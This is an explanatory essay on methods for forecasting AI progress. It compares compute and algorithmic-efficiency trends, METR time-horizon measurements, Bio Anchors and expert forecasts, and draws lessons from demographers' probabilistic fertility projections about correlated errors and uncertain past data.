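The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing at about that 2.5-fold rate. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had doubled about every nine months since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock of computing power must eventually slow to the same rate. It may already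 be close, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, compared with an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agents generate long sequences of steps, and newer chips do more of this work for the same number of raw operations. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives an improvement of nearly 1.8-fold that doesn't show up in a count of operations. Forecasters therefore need to choose a unit that suits the question, because training capacity and agent capacity can grow at very different rates.

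### From compute to capability

To predict capability from compute, forecasters usually multiply training compute *C* by algorithmic efficiency *A* to get effective compute, *AC*. If better methods double *A*, a company can train an equally capable model with half the training compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that METR's time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

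$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right)$$

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1 percent. They also assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. Since horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. A seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

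They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in log horizon within the families, or 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The line bent slightly at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

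Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, into their model. It projects a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If γ falls as models get larger, as the bend in the line suggests, even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

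These results depend on horizons growing at a steady rate, but their growth has since sped up. If γ is about 0.45, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and training compute grows fivefold a year, a 3.6-month doubling time requires algorithmic efficiency to grow more than 30-fold a year. They had estimated 3.5-fold for the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Algorithms may have improved that fast, or horizons may now respond more strongly to effective compute. The new tasks may also account for some of the difference. The model correctly identifies compute as a driver that could slow, but the driver that has changed most since then is probably algorithmic efficiency, which researchers measure worst.

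METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons altogether. It builds on the AI Futures Model, a more detailed forecast in which one parameter describing horizon growth could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's version cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8 and forecasts the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do:

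$$f = \frac{1}{1+(AC/E)^{-v}}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share of tasks it can do rises after that. Under METR's range for *v*, going from 50 to 73 percent could take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Algorithmic efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, and its later growth depends partly on how much research AI has automated.

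The median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032. It depends mainly on *v* and on how quickly improvements in algorithms become harder to find. The ranges for both are educated guesses, which a simpler model makes easier to see but not more accurate. METR thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

### Bio Anchors as a test

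Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, is old enough that we can check its inputs against what has happened since. It estimated when a company could afford to train an AI with human-level abilities. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much compute this might take, and took a weighted average of the results. She then projected how fast effective compute would grow and got a median date in the early 2050s.

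Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI, using an analysis by John Crox. Her figures for spending and for operations per dollar were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, so her estimate of growth in physical compute was somewhat too low. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, meaning efficiency tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

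A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. Cotra's requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude more training compute than the models of 2020 used.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

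The full model doesn't assume constant growth towards a single target, so its dates differ. But the correction has a similar effect on an updated version that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, moving its median from 2043 to 2030. It's too early to check that date, so the comparison tests only the inputs, and even Epoch AI's figure for algorithmic efficiency is an estimate.

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the component she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, since researchers could not optimize for that directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image model had become an easy task. But critics argued mostly about the biological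 comparisons. Keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out.

Better treatment of uncertainty might have helped. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices where she needed distributions. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. If Cotra had allowed efficiency to grow anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold a year, the rough calculation above would have ranged from 13 to 22 years because of that input alone.

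Epoch AI's own 2023 model, the Direct Approach, replaced the biological comparisons with measurements of how well language models predict text. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that it estimates how much scientific writing a judge must read to tell a language model from a human scientist, and then how much compute is needed to make that amount longer than a typical paper. The median date for transformative AI was 2033, but the result was sensitive to two numbers that Epoch AI had not measured: how much slower human judges are than ideal ones, and how long a language model must be able to fool them. Splitting a forecast into parts shows where the guesses are, but a forecaster still has to spend the most effort on the parts that affect the result most.

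### Errors that move together

Cotra's smaller errors pointed in the same direction as the large one, so they added up. To allow for this, a forecaster has to estimate how the errors in different drivers are correlated. Because the drivers multiply, their errors add on a log scale. With three drivers, each with standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

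$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{3+6\rho}$$

With σ = 0.3, the typical error in each driver is about 35 percent. If the errors are also normally distributed on the log scale, the 80% interval runs from the median divided by the factor in the last column to the median multiplied by it.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Factor for the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
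| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.2 |

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster assumes independence, the "80%" interval contains the outcome only 64% of the time, even if the forecaster has judged the uncertainty of every driver perfectly.

The UN's fertility model treated countries' random errors as independent, but the actual errors often went the same way in neighbouring countries. So the model's intervals for regions were too narrow, even though those for individual countries were about right. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) fitted the model to data up to 1990 and projected average fertility in 22 regions over the next four five-year periods. The 80% intervals contained 68% of the outcomes.

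Fosdick and Raftery had at most eleven periods from which to estimate each correlation, and far fewer for many pairs of countries. They therefore predicted each pair's correlation from whether the countries share a border, whether they belong to the same UN region and whether they had the same colonizer after 1945. When both countries have fewer than five children per woman, the estimated correlation is 0.46 for neighbours in the same region without a common colonizer, and 0.11 for countries with none of these links. The correlations are much lower when either country has higher fertility.

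With these correlations, the 80% intervals contained 75% of the regional outcomes, and coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 89% to 94%. The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data that included the test years. Adding the correlations did not change the intervals for individual countries, so a forecaster who checked only those would have missed the problem.

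Fosdick and Raftery show that the effect on a region depends on how its population is divided. Let *w* be each country's share of the region's women, ρ the correlation between two countries' errors (1 for a country paired with itself) and σ now the standard deviation of a single country's error. Once every country has completed its fertility decline, the variance of the region's average fertility is

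$$\sigma^2\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,\rho_{ij}$$

In Eastern Africa, where no country has more than 22 percent of the region's women, including the correlations triples the variance. In Eastern Asia, including them adds only 9 percent, because one country has 85 percent of the women and its error accounts for most of the error in the average. Correlation similarly matters most for an AI forecast when several drivers contribute similar amounts of uncertainty.

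There are good reasons to expect correlated errors in AI. If investors lose confidence, companies will spend less on chips and also run fewer experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the two growth rates move in exact proportion, so treating them as independent would be wrong. METR's timelines model, however, samples its main assumptions independently. METR finds that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. If each had a 10 percent chance, both would occur 1 percent of the time under independence, but about 3 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The two could easily be linked, for example if the problems left for AI researchers are generally harder than those they have solved.

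Some errors offset each other. For example, a surge in spending can push up chip prices, so each dollar buys fewer operations than expected. In the three-driver example, a correlation of −0.5 between spending and operations per dollar, with the third driver independent, lowers the total standard deviation from 0.52 to 0.42. A forecaster with only a few years of data can't estimate such correlations precisely, but can instead simulate the common cause by drawing one path for investment and letting chip prices, experiments and training runs all respond to it. The forecaster can then compare the resulting interval with past variation in the growth of training compute. If the interval is much narrower, the simulation has probably left out something that the drivers share.

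## Uncertain measurements of the past

Like ignoring correlations, treating uncertain past values as exact can make an interval too narrow. The UN's fertility model, for instance, starts every simulated future for a country from the same official figure. This does little harm in the United States, which registers nearly every birth, but Nigeria has no such register, so its current fertility is uncertain.

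Suppose the latest value has a standard error *s*, and that in each later period the true value moves off its expected path by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the forecast error *k* periods ahead is then

$$\sqrt{s^2 + k\sigma^2}$$

A forecaster who treats the latest value as exact ignores its measurement error, *s*. If *s* equals σ, the forecaster's interval should be 41 percent wider for the next period but only 5 percent wider for the tenth. Measurement error therefore matters most in the short run, unless it also distorts the slope. If the latest value is too low, a decline looks faster than it is, and the error grows as the forecaster extends the trend.

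### Fertility without birth records

Only about 80 of the world's 200 or so countries have long-standing, high-quality registers of births and deaths. For the other 120, demographers rely mostly on censuses and surveys, which can miss people or depend on women's memories of when their children were born. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) extended the UN's model to allow for the resulting uncertainty about past data.

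Liu and Raftery write each estimate *y* as

$$y = f + \delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\rho^2)$$

where *f* is the true fertility rate, δ is the bias of the source and ρ is the standard deviation of its random error. To estimate δ and ρ, they compared each source's past estimates with the UN's official figures. They let both depend on the kind of source and on how demographers had calculated fertility from it. The table gives some of the results for Nigeria, in children per woman.

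| Source | Bias | Standard deviation of random error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys, direct estimates | +0.11 | 0.38 |
| Censuses, direct estimates | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| Malaria surveys, indirect estimates | +0.75 | 1.09 |
| Other surveys, estimates by women's birth cohort | −1.06 | 0.49 |

According to the UN's figures, Nigerian fertility fell from about 6.7 children per woman in 1980 to 5.7 in 2015. Some of the data sources on Nigerian fertility have biases as large as that decline.

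The extended model corrects each estimate for its bias and gives less weight to noisy sources. It produces many possible fertility histories for each country, and each simulated future continues from one of them. In some histories Nigeria's fertility is already lower than the official figure, and in others it is higher. The method assumes that the UN's figures are right on average, so it can't detect a bias in them.

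Liu and Raftery tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 2005 and projecting fertility in 201 countries for the next two five-year periods. They compared past estimates with the UN figures published in 2008, because later editions contain corrections that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

| | UN method | With uncertain past |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the median (children per woman) | 0.250 | 0.242 |
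| Outcomes inside the 80% interval | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The median forecasts barely improved, but the intervals became nearly well calibrated. Assuming normally distributed forecast errors, the old 80% intervals needed to be about 14% wider and the old 95% intervals about 30% wider. No single adjustment would have fixed both, probably because the missing uncertainty was concentrated in countries with poor records. Liu and Raftery's intervals are noticeably wider for those countries and almost unchanged for most of Europe and North America.

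They also ran 1,000 simulations with data resembling Nigeria's to test how well the method recovers exactly known past values. The average error was 0.09 children for the period around 2003 but 0.20 for the period around 2013. Surveys ask women about earlier births, so later surveys keep adding evidence about any given year. The most recent value, from which the forecast starts, is therefore less certain than the value ten years earlier.

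### From 5 to 66 hours

The newest AI measurements are also the least certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations if the error is normal on a log scale, so the standard deviation in doublings is

$$\frac{\log_2(66/5.3)}{3.92} = \frac{3.64}{3.92} \approx 0.93$$

At one doubling every 3.6 months, this is more than three months of progress, and the whole interval covers 13 months. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, so a single standard deviation understates how high the true value might be. Cotra attributes the interval's width partly to the small number of very long tasks in METR's suite.

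Such noise makes it hard to tell how fast horizons are growing. After a year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is 1.6 doublings above one that doubles every seven months. That gap is only 1.7 times the standard error of a measurement like the one for Opus 4.6, even if the starting point is known exactly. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well and agreed about the past, but gave very different forecasts. Measuring more AIs helps less than it seems to, because they are all tested on the same tasks, so their measurements share some errors.

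The interval leaves out uncertainty from the method of calculation. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling, and affected earlier models less. METR's resampling of tasks and runs can't reveal such a mistake, because every resample goes through the same calculation.

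The choice of curve matters too, especially for the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two parameters, one for its position and one for its steepness. If an AI gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter and fall below 80% at a shorter task length, which lowers the AI's 80% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges this in a note on the limitations of time horizons. It says a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method readers could easily understand.

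### How long the tasks take people

A time horizon also depends on how accurately METR knows the human times. METR typically has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data put the easy version of the author's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

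ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons treating human times as uncertain, much as Liu and Raftery had treated fertility rates. Several of the results are easier to compare when converted to months of progress at the recent pace.

| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons | Months at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about each task's time | Intervals 14% wider | – |
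| Take failed attempts into account | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 |
| Make all times too long or too short by the typical difference between two people | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 |

Averaging only the successful attempts probably makes tasks look too short, since many of the people who failed would have needed longer. An error in the same direction on every task is more serious than random errors, which partly cancel out. But an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor raises or lowers METR's trend line without changing its slope, which is why the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

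An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, because stronger engineers finish faster, and the best AIs' measured horizons would be too low. Suppose this error grows from zero for the shortest tasks to a factor of two for the longest. The twelve measured doublings from GPT-2 to o3 would then be thirteen, and the true doubling time would be 8 percent shorter than the measured one. If the same error built up over just four recent doublings, the true doubling time for that period would be 20 percent shorter.

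### From human time to AI difficulty

METR's method also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption. They started from a version of the model that METR had already tried, in which all AIs share one slope:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here *p* and *t* are again the chance of success and the human time, and α is the ability of AI *j*. METR's headline method gives each AI its own β. Using one β for all AIs predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures, which is a small example of the benefit of pooling.

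Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ *t* with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a monotone spline, a smooth piecewise curve that never falls. The function is the same for all AIs, so it describes how the time a task takes humans converts into its difficulty for AIs. METR had earlier tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its human time suggests, and lets related tasks be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for an AI's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task. An AI either always succeeds or always fails on 83 percent of tasks, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than METR's original model assumes.

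To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group with models fitted to the other four. Both new models did better than the shared-slope model on all 12 combinations of four scoring methods and three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the fitted curves barely changed, so the new models do little to reduce the uncertainty about where a forecast made today should start.

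The AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed most because the spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI's 50% horizon is the time *h* at which *f*(log₂ *h*) equals α/β, so a small error in ability leads to

$$\text{error in } \log_2 h \approx \frac{\text{error in } \alpha/\beta}{f'(\log_2 h)}$$

where *f*′ is the steepness of the curve. If the curve is a fifth as steep in one region as elsewhere, an error of 0.2 doublings becomes a full doubling there.

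Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons on a log scale (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of ability on its tasks even where its figures in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, since none of these statistical models uses release dates. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than METR's longest, which take roughly 30 hours.

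### Whether the scale has a unit

A more basic objection to fitting trends to capability scores is that the scores may rank AIs correctly without showing how far apart they are. Lizka's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) argues that slopes and speed-ups mean nothing unless scores have natural units, which most lack. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 80 to 90 to 97 percent in successive years. The yearly gain falls from 10 points to 7, but on the log-odds scale it rises from 0.8 to 1.3. Both scales put the three results in the same order, and the test itself gives no reason to prefer either. The ECI has the same problem, because the distances between its scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes.

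Time horizons partly address this problem. Nguyen and Fithian compare them to the Lexile scale, which ties scores on reading tests to the difficulty of texts. An hour of human work means the same whichever AIs take the test, and two hours is twice as much. How long a task takes depends on the engineer, but if one engineer is always twice as fast as another, the ratios between task times are the same for both.

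However, the unit measures the length of tasks, not the ability to do them. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress, which is hard to believe. On a log scale, the rise is a more plausible 1.3 doublings, but even equal numbers of doublings can require very different gains in ability, as the flat part of the spline shows. The unit also works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on questions about videos, and another study that found the same for a broad range of paid work.

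How much this matters depends on the forecast. A forecaster can predict the time horizon on a specified set of tasks without assuming that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Concluding that AI capability itself is growing exponentially requires that assumption or something like it, and the data do not support it.

Demographers don't have this problem, because even a badly measured fertility rate refers to births that someone could have counted, so later evidence can correct it. Under China's one-child policy, many families hid births from the authorities, but primary school enrolments several years later showed many more children than officials had recorded. (Liu and Raftery left China out of their analysis because of this unusual bias.) The nearest equivalent to such a correction in AI is to rerun old models on better tasks, which is possible only while those models remain available.

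### Undisclosed compute and changes of test

Training compute has a clear unit, but AI companies often keep the figures for their leading models secret. Researchers can estimate them by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the training run. Independent errors of about 35 percent in three of these figures would combine like the three drivers earlier, making the estimate uncertain by about a factor of two either way. A factor of two is about five months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year.

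Biased estimates could also distort the trend. If companies disclosed the figures for older models but estimates for the newest ones were double the true values, measured growth of fivefold a year over four years would correspond to true growth of 4.2-fold a year. A forecaster could follow Liu and Raftery and give disclosed and estimated figures separate biases and error sizes. The best evidence for these would come from models whose developers revealed the compute after researchers had estimated it, although there may be too few such models to estimate a bias precisely.

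The same approach would help when METR changes its tasks, as it did in January and November 2026. To join two series, a forecaster needs AIs that METR has measured on both sets of tasks. If the difference between an AI's two horizons has a standard deviation of half a doubling, five such AIs give the average difference with a standard error of about 0.22 doublings. Any error in that average shifts every later point by the same amount, so measuring more AIs on only the new tasks doesn't reduce it. Without a correction, a task change that raised measured horizons by half a doubling would make a steady seven-month doubling time look like 5.4 months over a year that included the change.

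The adjustment is least reliable for the best AIs. They solve nearly all of the old tasks, so their old horizons are too uncertain to compare with the new ones. A forecaster has to estimate the difference from weaker AIs and assume it also applies to the best ones.

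## What expert judgement adds

Even after correcting past data, forecasters have to use judgement for choices that no data can settle, such as whether an adjustment estimated from weaker AIs also holds for the best ones. Experts can supply a full probability distribution for the future value, a prior for one parameter of a statistical model, or a late adjustment to a model's result. These options differ mainly in how easily later data can correct the experts.

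### Asking for the whole distribution

The demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov published probabilistic projections for the world and its main regions years before the UN did. In *Expert-Based Probabilistic Population Projections* (1998) and related work, they asked demographers for low, central and high values of future fertility, life expectancy and migration in each region. They assumed that the true value had a fixed probability, such as 90%, of falling between the low and high values, fitted a normal distribution to that range, and simulated many futures from these distributions.

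Suppose experts expect a region's fertility to be 1.8, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 2.2. A normal distribution with that range has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the experts are overconfident and such ranges actually contain only 70% of outcomes, the right standard deviation is 0.39, and every interval from the simulation should be about 60% wider. Raftery and colleagues object that the method depends on the experts' ability to state such bounds, which may not be accurate. The method also has no formal step for correcting the bounds with new data.

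A larger panel doesn't help much if its members share the same views. The formula for the average error of many countries also applies to experts. If each expert's error has standard deviation σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel's average error has a standard deviation of 0.74σ with ten experts and 0.71σ with a thousand. American demographers in the 1930s agreed that population growth was ending, and asking more of them would not have revealed the baby boom.

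Where experts disagree, the combined distribution has to include the disagreement:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}$$

The variance of a combined expert forecast is the average variance that experts state for their own forecasts plus the variance of their central estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI. The combined standard deviation is then about 1.41 times that of a typical expert. If the combined distribution is normal and well calibrated, a typical expert's 80% interval would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time.

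The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the same panel, first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that events matched that scenario most closely. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Sarma and colleagues report that changes in framing can move experts' dates for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years. In one survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

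For very long horizons, forecasters have little choice but to ask experts. In the UN's original model of countries that have completed their fertility decline, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.10 per five-year period, and 89 percent of any gap from the long-run level remains after each period. The standard deviation of fertility around that level can therefore never exceed

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{1-0.89^2}} \approx 0.22$$

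It comes within 5 percent of this limit after 50 years. With the long-run level fixed at 2.1, the model would give an 80% interval of about 1.8 to 2.4 children for 2300, almost the same as for 2070. Such a narrow interval for 2300 is hard to justify from 60 years of data.

In *Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (2023), Raftery and Ševčíková extended the UN's method to 2300 because estimating the damage from carbon emissions requires population forecasts that far ahead. They combined the statistical model with the judgements of a panel of demographers, who also reviewed the results. They found that the world's population would probably stabilize in the 22nd century and decline in the 23rd. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for generations, so there is no evidence that its intervals, which express the panel's uncertainty, are calibrated.

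### Setting one parameter

The UN's demographers gave experts a narrower task when critics disputed the assumed long-run fertility level of 2.1 children per woman. Basten, Coleman and Gu had pointed out that national statistical agencies in East Asia projected lower fertility than the UN did, and that surveys showed little desire for more children. When Raftery and colleagues revised the model to let the long-run level vary between countries, they gave its world average a prior that treated every value from 0 to 2.1 as equally likely. They chose 2.1 as the upper limit because everyone who had criticized the old assumption thought it too high.

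The data then raised the lower end of the range, practically ruling out a world average under 1.6. Expert opinion therefore decided only the upper end, and anyone who disagrees can change that limit and rerun the model. A single limit is much easier to examine than a panel's complete forecast for 2100.

The weakness of this prior is that it rules out values above 2.1. If the true average were 2.2, no amount of data could move the estimate past 2.1. The model's cap on long-run gains in life expectancy, 1.15 years per five-year period, has the same weakness. A prior that gave values above 2.1 a low but positive probability would have expressed nearly the same opinion and allowed data to correct it.

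Raftery and colleagues also left out judgement where they had enough data. They estimated the part of their model that covers the gap between women's and men's life expectancy without any priors. An AI forecaster could likewise estimate the current doubling time from data and ask experts how it might change.

### Adjusting a trend by hand

AI forecasters have more often started from a trend and then adjusted it because they doubted it would last. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts on AI and other risks and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

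Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared some of these forecasts with Epoch AI's extrapolations of past trends. She also put the forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model to estimate dates for transformative AI, defined here as the world economy growing to at least 15 percent above its previous record within a year.

| | Epoch AI's extrapolation | Superforecasters | Experts |
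|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

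The ranges are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80 percent intervals and the forecasters' run from the median of their 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th. The forecasters' figure for spending growth is also an average up to 2050. Even so, the gap is large. Growth of 11 percent a year multiplies spending by 15 over the 26 years from 2024, while Epoch AI's lowest rate would do so in about nine years.

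The forecasters gave sensible reasons. Some noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed stuck at around $10 million, that developers were running short of text to train on, and that technology companies were cutting budgets. The efficiency question used the measure from Cotra's main source, the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier. On that measure, efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year. Some teams extended this rate, while others argued that such fast growth usually falls back towards the average. The table shows that the second view prevailed, because even the optimistic end of each group's range is slightly below the past trend.

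Later evidence favors the trends. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is far above both groups' ranges, although its estimate is for language models rather than image classifiers. OpenAI's spending on compute covers much more than one training run, but its two- to threefold yearly growth is hard to reconcile with a long plateau.

The last two rows of the table show a much larger adjustment. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance below 4%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, which assumes that enough compute is sufficient for transformative AI. But an adjustment this large amounts to replacing the model, and nobody can test it unless the forecasters state which step they reject.

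By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
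| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither domain experts nor superforecasters were more accurate overall. The experts also expected more from green technology, and there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology in their own field rather than better information.

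Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026, a more recent period of much faster progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have done well to take what company leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it to happen in 6 to 18 months.

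| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
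| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning that recent revenue is scaled up to a full year. Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent only in 2030. Todd's revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

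The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In Murphy and colleagues' study, the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

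Todd traces these errors to two habits. First, Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, because forecasters in early 2025 could see that progress had sped up in 2024 but not whether this would last. Second, Todd treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent on a benchmark as comparable to a rise from 2 to 4 percent. On the log-odds scale, the rise from 2 to 4 percent is a gain of 0.71, over three times the gain from 10 to 12 percent and close to the 0.81 gain from 10 to 20 percent. Fitting a bounded curve would have prevented this second mistake, and it requires no expertise in AI.

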